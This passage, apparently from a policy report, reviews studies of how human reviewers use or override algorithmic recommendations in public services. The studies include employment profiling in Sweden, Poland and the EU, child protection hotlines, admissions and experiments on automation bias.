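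Every radiologist saw the same run of ten correct suggestions, so the study can't show how much that run contributed to the later mistakes. A benefits reviewer whose system is wrong 5% of the time would see far more correct recommendations for each wrong one than the radiologists did. If trust grows with each correct answer, the reviewer could miss a larger share of errors. But errors may be easier to spot in a claim, because its documents can flatly contradict a recommendation, whereas categorising a mammogram depends more on judgement.

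### Explaining the score to employment counsellors

An office can give reviewers more information by explaining how a system reached its recommendation or by improving their access to the client's documents. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, tested explanations in a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed there, a counsellor must assess that person's risk of long-term unemployment, which means being involuntarily out of work for a year or more.

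From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's prediction of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, as a probability and as a rating of low, medium or high. They could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The researchers randomly chose three of the centres, with 79 counsellors, to also receive an explanation of the prediction. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the prediction. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on which jobseekers had become long-term unemployed.

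The explanations came from SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that divides a prediction among the facts used to make it. Suppose a model uses only two facts about Ruth, her age and her reason for leaving her job. The average jobseeker's predicted risk is 30%. Adding Ruth's age alone would raise it to 45%, her reason for leaving alone to 40%, and both together to 70%. Her age contributes 15 points if it is added first (45 − 30) and 30 points if it is added second (70 − 40). SHAP takes the average, 22.5 points. The same method gives 17.5 points for her reason for leaving, and the two contributions add up to the 40-point difference between Ruth and the average jobseeker.

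The real model used 95 facts, of which the screen listed six. For a high rating, it showed the six that had raised the predicted risk most. For a low rating, it showed the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, it showed three of each.

Such a list describes the model, but counsellors can easily mistake it for a description of the world. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the example of a jobseeker over 56. If the screen lists this fact, it raised the model's output, but that doesn't prove that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment. The list can also mislead when facts overlap. If a model uses both age and years of work experience, SHAP may divide the credit between them, so that each seems less important than it would alone.

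The model and the counsellors disagreed in particular about college education. The model tended to associate it with a higher risk, while counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower the ratings of graduates. In 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk, counsellors who saw explanations were less accurate than those who did not. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six reasons and about 14 points when it was.

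Wan and colleagues think that seeing college education on the list drew counsellors' attention to their disagreement with the model and away from other relevant facts. The researchers did not measure attention, but their results fit this explanation. Most of the loss came from cases in which counsellors lowered the rating. Seeing the disputed fact also made counsellors more confident when they kept the model's rating and less confident when they changed it. Counsellors never learned whether their assessments were right, so they could not find out that their view of graduates was misleading them.

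The experiment has limits that matter for screen design. The researchers randomised only six centres. The key comparison is between different kinds of case, so a general difference in skill between centres would not explain the result, but a difference in local job markets for graduates might. The pandemic began halfway through and may have kept some people out of work whom counsellors had reasonably expected to find a job. A high rating might also lead to help that gets someone into work, which would make a good prediction look wrong. Finally, the main finding concerns a single disputed fact.

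*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in an AI's recommendations. This falls short of the improvement that designers hope for, though it is different from a loss of accuracy.

An explanation also cannot replace the case file. Counsellors in both groups usually met the jobseeker in person, and the experiment did not vary what they could find out about that person. In Ruth's case, a SHAP list might include "reason for leaving: voluntary", which would accurately explain why the system proposed a refusal. But the list would not show the adjudicator that the file contains a photograph the system never read.

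### Reviewers who have the whole file

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. They could also read the full application, including essays and recommendation letters, though the letters were not used to train the models.

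The researchers had built two models with similar overall accuracy, trained on slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore measure how much a more favourable score improved an applicant's chances, without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

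Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the more favourable score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The result rules out that officers mostly copied the score, but a smaller influence remains possible. Plausible effects range from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, an increase of 1.1 percentage points would improve their chances by more than a quarter. In 45% of these cases, the two scores were only one point apart, which gave officers little to react to.

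The contrast with the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had only a short card of facts, suggests that a full file helps people resist bad advice. But the settings also differ in other ways. The university used its scores to help officers decide which applications to read early, and it made no decisions automatically. A benefits reviewer who sees a proposed refusal and a button to confirm it is under more pressure to agree. The experiment also didn't test the effect of having the file, since all the officers had it, or measure whether their decisions were right.

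Lee and colleagues also describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screen calls to a child welfare hotline. These workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The study was not a randomised comparison, but it shows that staff can sometimes recognise and reject a bad score, apparently by using other information.

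### Permission to change the answer

Authority to change a result helps only if the reviewer can tell which results need changing. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied this authority in an online experiment in Switzerland in 2021. The 292 participants, many of them university students, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject.

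Participants chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that each was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to use the prediction unchanged, while the other 184 could change it however they liked. Everyone could earn more money by being accurate.

People chose the model about 73% of the time when they could adjust its answers, compared with 66% when they couldn't. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had already found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can make even small corrections. An agency that wants staff to accept a new tool therefore has a reason to let them change its output, whether or not the changes improve it.

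In this experiment, participants who could amend the predictions made them slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when participants could intervene, compared with 17.4 when nobody could change the predictions. Those who could intervene changed 63% of the recommendations they received, so unthinking approval does not explain the result. They were also more confident in their predictions than people who had no power to amend. These findings give some support to Ben Green's concern that human review makes people trust a system without making it safer.

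Participants intervened slightly less often when the recommendation was badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova classed a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as the worst quarter were. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if it was a large error and 11.3 if it was a smaller one. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

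However, the participants had almost no way of knowing when to intervene. They saw only the nine facts that the model used. A recommendation was badly wrong when a student had done much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing on the screen showed that this had happened. Ruth's adjudicator would be in the same position if she saw only the system's summary, but with the photograph she could recognise a bad refusal. The experiment shows that the power to amend is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show that reviewers with more information would misuse that power.

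*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI advice to judges, distinguishes relevant facts that a judge may know but the algorithm doesn't, such as signs of remorse, from noise that may influence the judge, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. An override improves the decision if it draws more on the missing facts than on the noise. In a benefits office, Ruth's messages are a missing fact, while irritation at the spelling in her statement would be noise.

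Professionals who have met the client can still get this balance wrong. In the employment experiment, among high-risk cases without the disputed fact about education, counsellors who saw no explanations were correct less often when they lowered the model's rating than when they kept it, by about 43 percentage points. They did not choose at random which ratings to change, and the pandemic may have made their optimism look worse than it was. Still, the gap is too large for an employment service to assume that its counsellors' changes make the ratings more accurate.

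According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, algorithmic risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and judges often override the scores. Few studies show when those overrides make decisions better or worse. Swedish employment records offer some evidence on this for jobseekers.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also catch mistakes more readily for some clients than for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, use the term "selective adherence" for one form of this, in which people follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In experiments published in 2023, they tested for it in decisions about teachers.

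In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, which the researchers took as a lack of evidence for automation bias. This comparison is a narrower test than counting how often people follow wrong advice, since participants could have trusted both sources too much.

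A second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. If reviewers in a benefits office behaved this way, a tool that made the same number of mistakes for every group could still lead to unequal decisions.

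Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran this experiment shortly after a scandal over discrimination against families who received childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but the effect may also be weaker among officials in general, or less reliable than the second experiment suggested. Their work therefore doesn't establish that civil servants follow advice selectively based on ethnicity.

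*‘Just like I thought’* found a related pattern that doesn't depend on ethnicity. Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends police action. They trusted and followed its advice when it agreed with their professional judgement. This should help them reject bad advice when their judgement is good, but a good recommendation may fail to correct an officer's prejudice. An adjudicator who believes that people seldom have a good reason for walking out of a job would quickly accept a recommendation to refuse Ruth's claim, but might be suspicious of a recommendation to pay her.

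Real decisions can show the same asymmetry. Lee and colleagues summarise Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

An overall detection rate would hide such a difference. Suppose an office tests its reviewers on 100 seeded wrongful refusals of claimants, half with names typical of the majority and half with minority names. If reviewers correct 30 of the 50 majority-name cases and 10 of the 50 minority-name cases, the overall detection rate is 40%, but claimants with minority names are only a third as likely to have the mistake corrected. The office has to report results by group to find this out, and it should do the same for wrongful overrides.

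### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can measure over-reliance by having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation, which is also the best-tested remedy for it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil who rarely spoke in class took notes and finished the set work. The incorrect AI recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on pupils at random.

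Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and 80 to see it first. Another 80 had no AI. The recommendations came from GPT-4, and Yan edited them so that each trainee received six that matched an expert panel's answer and six that were wrong but plausible. A final answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched the panel's choice.

When the recommendation was wrong, trainees who answered before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. They copied the wrong recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other group. Their accuracy was similar to that of trainees who had no AI, so answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm from bad advice. When the recommendation was right, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to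 chance.

Half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, which makes answering first look more useful than it would be in an office with an accurate tool. If 50 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, answering first would produce about eight more right decisions on those 50. On the other 950, a drop in accuracy of one percentage point would produce nine or ten fewer, so the office would gain nothing overall. With the same two differences in accuracy, answering first would reduce total errors only if more than about 6% of the recommendations were wrong.

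The loss on good recommendations is also very uncertain. Yan's figures are consistent with a loss of about 12 percentage points or a gain of nearly three. With a 12-point loss, an office would lose more than 100 right decisions in the same 1,000 while saving eight. The results of *Beyond AI advice* also make some loss plausible.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) also tested the order of advice and judgement in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants in their two experiments judged criminal defendants and received support from a supposed AI system before or after making their own judgement. Wrong support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. Yan's later experiment supports this finding in a different kind of work, and Yan also tested good advice.

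Neither experiment used benefits staff, and trainee teachers may be easier to sway than an experienced adjudicator. An adjudicator with four minutes per claim might write "refuse" after glancing at the summary, and if the system then proposed refusal too, it would reinforce her mistake. Having the reviewer answer before she sees the proposal makes most sense for proposed refusals, where an error does the most harm, and only if she can read the file first.

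### Warnings, training and wording

Vicente and Matute had found that people kept making an AI system's mistakes after they stopped using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that a warning reduced this effect. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI system that consistently gave wrong recommendations for one kind of sample, and later classified similar samples without any AI.

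If an agency discovers a fault in its tool, switching the tool off may not correct the mistakes caseworkers have learned from it. They may still believe, for example, that a certain kind of resignation never qualifies. The agency would need to tell them what the tool got wrong, because a warning that the AI sometimes errs is less informative. The experiment mainly measured errors on the misleading samples, so it does not settle whether warnings also discourage people from following good advice.

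Training people about AI has produced weaker results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, cites research in which lessons about AI did not change participants' trust in it. In other studies, greater knowledge of AI had no effect on decision quality or was associated with worse decisions. An agency should be wary of treating a training course as proof that its reviewers can oversee a system.

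Showing people the system's level of certainty has had mixed effects. In one study in the review, it improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the certainty shown was high. That is a problem for benefits work, where a system can assign high certainty to a refusal because it has missed a document that would change the answer.

The wording of a recommendation may also affect whether people agree with it. The same review reports that clinicians agreed with an AI system more often when it recommended an action than when it described its findings. Ruth's adjudicator might respond differently to "Refuse: voluntary quit" and "No evidence found that the claimant reported unsafe staffing". She can learn what to look for only from the second, and if she can open the photograph, she can see within a minute that the finding is wrong.

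## Records of how often caseworkers depart from recommendations, and with what results

An agency's records can show how often caseworkers overrode a recommendation, but they seldom show what would have happened if the caseworkers had followed it. The Swedish Public Employment Service is an exception, because its booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random. Rambjer used this to compare 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022 with the decisions they would have made if they had strictly followed the service's profiling tool.

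### What the caseworkers saw and could change

A newly unemployed person in Sweden registers online and has a remote meeting with a caseworker, usually within two weeks. The caseworker decides whether the person should look for work alone or join a programme. Private companies provide job search assistance, which includes coaching and interview practice. Intensive support includes vocational training and language courses. The decision can affect the person's income, because someone who refuses a programme may face a benefit sanction.

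The tool used 26 facts, including the jobseeker's age, country of birth, disability status, desired occupation and past periods of unemployment. It had little detailed information about individuals, so it relied heavily on figures for their postcode, such as local unemployment and median income. It estimated each person's chances of full-time and part-time work within six months and added the two to produce a score from 0 to 1. It recommended that people who scored above a cut-off search for work alone. The cut-off was 0.2 in most cases and higher for people who had been unemployed for longer.

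Caseworkers saw the recommended category but never the score, so a person just above the cut-off looked the same on the screen as someone almost certain to find a job.

The tool classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, when random classification would have achieved 57%. Its training data were also poor. When the service checked case files by hand, 20% to 25% mentioned a job or full-time course missing from its registers. The service introduced a new tool in April 2023 and put its accuracy at 74.9%.

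Caseworkers could freely move people between searching alone and intensive support. They needed a committee's approval to move anyone into job search assistance. The service strongly advised them not to move people out of it, and they had to record a reason if they did.

### Who received support

Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation on whether to search alone or join a programme in 13.5% of cases. The table gives the counts for a slightly larger version of the sample.

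| Tool's recommendation | Searched alone | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

The two zeros suggest that requiring a committee's approval almost completely prevented one kind of override. Where caseworkers had more freedom, they overrode 9% of recommendations to search alone and 54% of recommendations to join a programme. Of the 16,666 people who received support, the tool would have left about two-thirds to search alone.

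Although caseworkers rarely overrode recommendations overall, they largely decided for themselves who received support. For people close to the cut-off, the recommendation had no visible effect on the decision. These caseworkers would probably pass most legal tests of meaningful human involvement.

The service did not record decisions in a single place, so Rambjer had to infer many of them. She generally counted people as having joined a programme if they started one within three months. Someone whose course began after four months would therefore count as having searched for work alone, as would someone who was offered a course but found a job before it started. Some of the 4,034 apparent overrides of intensive support may be such cases.

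### Estimating the results of strict adherence

Rambjer judged how well caseworkers chose the people most in need by the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. If two caseworkers each leave 87 of 100 jobseekers to search alone, the one who is better at spotting who needs help will see more of her 87 find work. The measure is fair only for comparing caseworkers who leave the same share of people to search alone, because when a caseworker supports more people, those left have better prospects.

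Measuring the tool in the same way is harder because caseworkers put some people into programmes whom the tool would have left out, and nobody can observe how those people would have done without a programme. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rambjer dealt with it using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed to study judges' bail decisions.

This example of the method uses invented figures. The method ranks all jobseekers by their hidden score and keeps the top 87%, the group that the tool would leave to search alone. Some caseworkers left 80% of their clients in this group to search alone, and 62% of those clients found work. Others left 90%, and 60% of those found work. Because jobseekers were assigned to caseworkers almost at random, the difference comes from the caseworkers' choices, not from some having more promising clients.

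The employment rate falls by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share left to search alone. Extending that trend to 100%, where everyone in the group searches alone, gives 58%, the estimated employment rate if caseworkers followed the tool. If caseworkers who left 87% of all their clients to search alone saw 56.7% of them find work, their choices were 1.3 points worse than the tool's.

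The estimate is reliable only if jobseekers were assigned to caseworkers at random and the straight line is a good fit. Jobseekers chose a time slot without knowing which caseworker would take it, and tests found almost no link between clients' characteristics and how often their caseworkers overrode the tool. Caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search alone, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

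### Support for people who needed it less

Caseworkers' overrides targeted support less accurately at the people most in need. The difference on the employment measure was 1.3 percentage points, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. For every 1,000 jobseekers, caseworkers gave about 126 a place in a programme. About 11 more of those places went to people who would have found work on their own than under the tool's choices.

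The tool should not have been very hard to beat, since it was only 1.8 points better than choosing people by lottery. Caseworkers were about 0.5 points better than a lottery. (The paper's text has "worse" in one place, but its table and other figures support "better".) The service had also weakened the tool by making the cut-off depend on time spent unemployed, which moved places from people at high risk early in their unemployment to people who had been out of work longer. Without this adjustment, the tool would have beaten a lottery by 2.8 points, and fewer than 5% of caseworkers would have beaten the tool.

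Caseworkers may instead have been trying to help the people who would benefit most. Let y be a person's chance of finding work alone, g the amount by which a programme would raise that chance, and α the weight the agency gives to need, between 0 and 1. In Rambjer's model, the value of giving that person a place is

α × (1 − y) + (1 − α) × g.

Suppose Ruth Keller has a 30% chance of finding work without a course and a 35% chance with one. The same course would raise another jobseeker's chance from 60% to 80%. Ruth needs help more, but the other jobseeker would gain more from it. Under the formula, Ruth should get the place only if α is above one third. A caseworker who gave it to the other jobseeker would score worse on need but would raise expected employment more.

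If caseworkers had made this trade successfully, overrides should have increased employment overall. Rambjer tested this by comparing people who happened to meet caseworkers with high and low override rates. Compared with no overrides, an average override rate reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. At 12 months, the estimated loss was about 0.7 points, with a plausible range from a 2.1-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. Estimated earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

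Most of the early loss seems to have come from which people caseworkers placed in programmes, not how many. Caseworkers placed more people than the tool recommended, and people on a course have less time to look for work, which could explain part of the loss. But leaving out people who were still in a programme after six months changed the estimate only slightly.

It is unclear which overrides caused the harm. Moving people into a programme against the tool's recommendation seemed to reduce their chance of work within six months, while excusing people from a programme it recommended seemed to raise it. Both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be zero.

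### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended a programme to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers gave support to 15.3% and 12.7% respectively, narrowing the gap mainly by supporting nearly twice as many Swedish-born people as the tool recommended.

Rambjer considers the tool biased against natives because the gap in its recommendations was larger than the difference in the two groups' job prospects seemed to justify. By her definition, a group whose members are on average half as likely to find work should receive support at twice the rate. This standard is debatable for a tool that selects only the tenth of jobseekers at highest risk. Two groups with fairly similar average prospects can have very different numbers of people with the worst prospects, so even a tool that judged every individual correctly could recommend support for the two groups at very unequal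 rates.

More support did not help natives find work sooner. Overrides at the average rate reduced their full-time employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate for immigrants is a loss of 0.9 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.1, so they may have lost as much as natives did. Rambjer's conclusion that immigrants' employment was unaffected goes beyond this evidence.

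### Were the overrides mistakes?

Caseworkers often gave sensible reasons for overriding recommendations of job search assistance. In about 1,900 of the 3,161 recorded cases, the jobseeker already had some work or would soon start a job, sat on a company's board, or was getting help from an organisation run by employers and unions. The service's guidelines generally made such people ineligible, and the tool's inputs did not include these facts. Those with a job or the prospect of one were 23.5 percentage points more likely to find full-time work within six months than the average jobseeker would be without a programme.

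In another 502 cases, the caseworker wrote that the person had a good chance of finding work without help. These people beat the same benchmark by 6.8 points. Caseworkers could evidently predict job prospects to some extent, at least when they had to give a reason. They may also have known these clients' situations better, because people usually became eligible for job search assistance only after six months or more of unemployment.

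In 195 cases, the jobseeker had declined the programme and the caseworker let them search alone. These jobseekers' employment rate was 32 percentage points below the benchmark, so the decisions make caseworkers' results look much worse on the measure of need. But insisting on the programme could have led to a sanction, and for someone with no savings, keeping the benefit may matter more than a place on a course. The study measures only employment and earnings from work, so it cannot show whether avoiding a sanction was worth missing the programme.

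Caseworkers made 10,953 overrides that moved people from searching alone to intensive support, and they did not have to give a reason for any of them. These were the most common overrides, so the service cannot tell which of them were sensible. If caseworkers recorded a short reason for every override, in either direction, the service could compare how overrides made for different reasons turned out.

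The comparison also favours the tool because caseworkers could not see the score. The tool recommended programmes to about 9% of jobseekers, while caseworkers gave places to almost 13%. To compare the two at the same number of places, Rambjer gives the tool's extra places to the people just above the cut-off, whom caseworkers could not have identified without the score. Showing caseworkers the score might have closed part of the gap, but the study cannot show how much.

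The 2023 tool instead lists the facts that most influenced its prediction, and caseworkers may now override it without a committee's approval. Such a list may not improve decisions, given the results of the experiment with employment counsellors elsewhere in the EU.

The follow-up may also have been too short, since a vocational course can take months to complete and its full benefit may not appear within a year. The 12-month employment results cover fewer than half of the decisions. If the service wants to raise employment, it may also need a tool designed for that purpose. In a case study of long-term unemployment, Zezulka and Genin (2024) found that predicting how each person would do with and without training allowed better targeting than a risk score.

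The study excludes many vulnerable clients. People who lacked an electronic ID or needed a translator were left out because they went to local offices, where caseworkers were not randomly assigned. Rambjer also left out young people and those the service had sent to special programmes because of earlier long-term unemployment. Caseworkers might improve more on the tool's recommendations for these clients, whose circumstances the tool may capture less well, or they might make more mistakes.

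The one in five caseworkers who beat the tool had similar experience and pay to the rest and overrode it slightly less often, in 12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%. Within six months, 42.7% of their clients had full-time work, compared with 37.5% of other caseworkers' clients. This difference overstates their skill, because Rambjer identified them partly by how many of their clients found work. A fairer test would identify the best caseworkers from one year's results and check whether they still did better than the rest the next year.

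*Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that employment counsellors in Flanders, Belgium, seem to have valuable information about people's job prospects that the tool lacks. But the Flemish service used algorithmic assignment for only a small fraction of the jobseekers studied, so the study provides little evidence about overrides. Rambjer adds that it does not correct for the effect of counsellors' own decisions on whether people found work. Even if counsellors do know something useful, their overrides may not improve on the tool.

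### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a situation much like a test with deliberately planted errors, but with real families. The county's hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that rates each call from 1 to 20 using records about the family. If the tool predicts an especially high risk that a child will be removed from home, it displays a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

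The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made the tool display incorrect scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined 10,946 calls from the tool's first 17 months in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which extends their 2020 paper on the fault. Only 22% of the displayed scores matched the scores they later calculated from the records. Another 53% were too low and 24% were too high, though many of the errors were small. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it.

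Workers investigated calls that qualified for a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. After the tool was introduced, the share of calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that qualified for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest, so workers had not simply ignored the tool.

Workers were more likely to investigate a call when the displayed score was too low than when a call with the same recalculated score was displayed correctly. The fault did not affect calls at random, and the calls with understated scores may have been more worrying in ways that workers could see. When investigated, these calls were also more likely to lead to services for the family or a reopened case, which suggests that workers had recognised real risks that the displayed score understated.

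The study does not give a detection rate for the hotline, because the recalculated scores are only predictions. It also does not show how workers would have handled wrong scores on calls that gave no other sign of danger.

In 41 calls, the tool mistakenly displayed a flag. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these calls, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they fit the concern that requiring a supervisor's approval for an override makes staff more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

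Workers were well placed to catch the fault's effects. They could hear the caller's account and open the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues think this access and experience may have helped, but their study could not separate their effects.

The workers also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool's score would have produced. Relying on the score alone would have meant investigating 66% of calls about Black children and 51% of other calls. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine percentage points, which was the same as before the tool.

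### Better choices without following the score

Child protection teams in a Colorado county made better decisions when they could consult an algorithm, even though they did not investigate the children it scored highly more often. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial there from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers reviewed reports of suspected maltreatment and decided which families to investigate. They could consult the algorithm for a randomly chosen subset of families.

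The algorithm used a family's past contact with child protection services to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It showed a score from 1 to 20 but did not recommend a decision. It did not use the new report that the team was discussing. Teams did not have to consult it, but their notes show that they did so in at least 73% of cases.

In the trial of 4,681 children, those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and narrowly met the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way of combining them. The results are encouraging but do not establish the size of the benefit precisely.

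Teams investigated the same share of families whether or not they had the score, but they chose different families. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with about 6% when it did not. Among children the teams chose not to investigate, those whose teams had the score also seemed to come to less harm later.

The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When they had the score, teams wrote more often about siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Almost all of the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new report added. They acknowledge that a simple reminder to consider the history might have had some of the same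 effect.

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the trial had no group in which it did. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm, but teams with the score still did better than it under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps. The difference could be due to chance, and the algorithm was a weak comparison because it did not use any information about the current allegation. The evidence that the score improved the teams' decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the teams outperformed the algorithm.

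### When discretion is likely to help

The Swedish and Colorado results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Colorado's teams did better with a tool than without one, while Swedish caseworkers using a tool did worse than the tool would have done alone. The Swedish study did not test whether the caseworkers would have done even worse without the tool.

| Setting | Comparison | What staff knew that the tool did not | What staff saw |
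|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish employment service | Caseworkers' choices against strict adherence | Jobseekers' answers at a remote meeting | A recommended category |
| Pennsylvania hotline | Calls with correct and incorrect scores | The call and the correct records | A score and sometimes a flag |
| Colorado child protection | Teams with and without the score | The new report | A score with no recommendation |

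The workplaces also differed in ways that could affect how well staff use discretion. In both child protection agencies, staff had the new allegation, a specific and important piece of information that the tool lacked. Colorado had also told its teams what the score covered, so they knew what was left for them to judge. When Swedish caseworkers had an equally useful fact, such as a job that was about to start, their overrides worked well. Otherwise, they had to judge from a conversation how likely a stranger was to find work and how much a course would help.

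Swedish caseworkers probably had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Jobseekers have no personal caseworker and may meet a different one each time, and local offices take over those who join programmes. A caseworker who wrongly leaves someone to search alone may therefore never learn of the mistake. The employment service could tell caseworkers how their former clients had fared, including clients for whom they had followed the recommendation.

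The Swedish caseworkers' task was also less clearly defined than that of child protection staff. Child protection staff have to balance safety against intrusion, but everyone agrees that they should prevent serious injuries. The Swedish caseworkers were supposed to prioritise people at high risk, help more people into work and consider clients' wishes. The service didn't tell them how much weight to give each aim, so two conscientious caseworkers could make opposite decisions about the same person.

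Colorado's teams also had to agree unanimously, while Swedish caseworkers generally decided alone. In a team, a colleague may question a hasty judgement before it affects a family. But the Colorado trial did not compare teams with individuals, and none of the studies separately varied what staff knew, what feedback they received or how clear their aims were. These differences are plausible explanations that an agency would need to test.

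Decisions about benefit eligibility may be more like the hotline's decisions than those in Swedish job support. Ruth's photograph gives an adjudicator a specific fact with a clear legal meaning, but it would hardly help the adjudicator predict whether Ruth would find work within six months.

An agency could therefore make it easy for caseworkers to override a recommendation that misses a specific fact, such as "starts a new job on 3 March" or "told her supervisor about the staffing". It could ask for a second opinion on overrides based on an impression, such as "seems motivated", until it knows how they turn out. If it also assigns clients to staff at random, it can repeat the Swedish analysis with its own records to find out which overrides help.

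## Interviews and workplace observation

Counsellors at Poland's job centres accepted more than 99% of the categories that a computer assigned to their clients. The categories may have been right, the counsellors may have been afraid to change them, or they may have influenced the result before it appeared on the screen. An override log looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to ask staff why they left a result unchanged, or watch them work.

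### How Poland sorted the unemployed

Poland introduced its profiling tool in 2014 to decide which kinds of support each unemployed person could apply for. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) studied the tool using ministry documents, official statistics, and interviews with staff and clients.

The tool was a fixed scoring rule with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records of details such as the person's age, sex, education, disability, length of unemployment and any missed appointments or refused job offers. A counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and the software used these to calculate the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". It then proposed one of three categories, called profiles. The table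 gives the share of clients in each, as reported in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

| Profile | Assumed job prospects | Support the person could apply for | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Best | A limited range, including a subsidy to start a business; profile II support in exceptional cases | 2% |
| II | Middling | The widest range, including training and subsidised work, if the office had the money | 65% |
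| III | Worst | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that few offices offered | 33% |

The profile could affect people's income, even though it did not decide whether they received unemployment benefit. People in profile II could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate, while people in profile III lost access to most of the help that might have led to paid work. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. People had no right to appeal the profile itself, though many complained through administrative law. Others did not know they had a profile, and one unemployed person had to ask the researcher what the profiles were.

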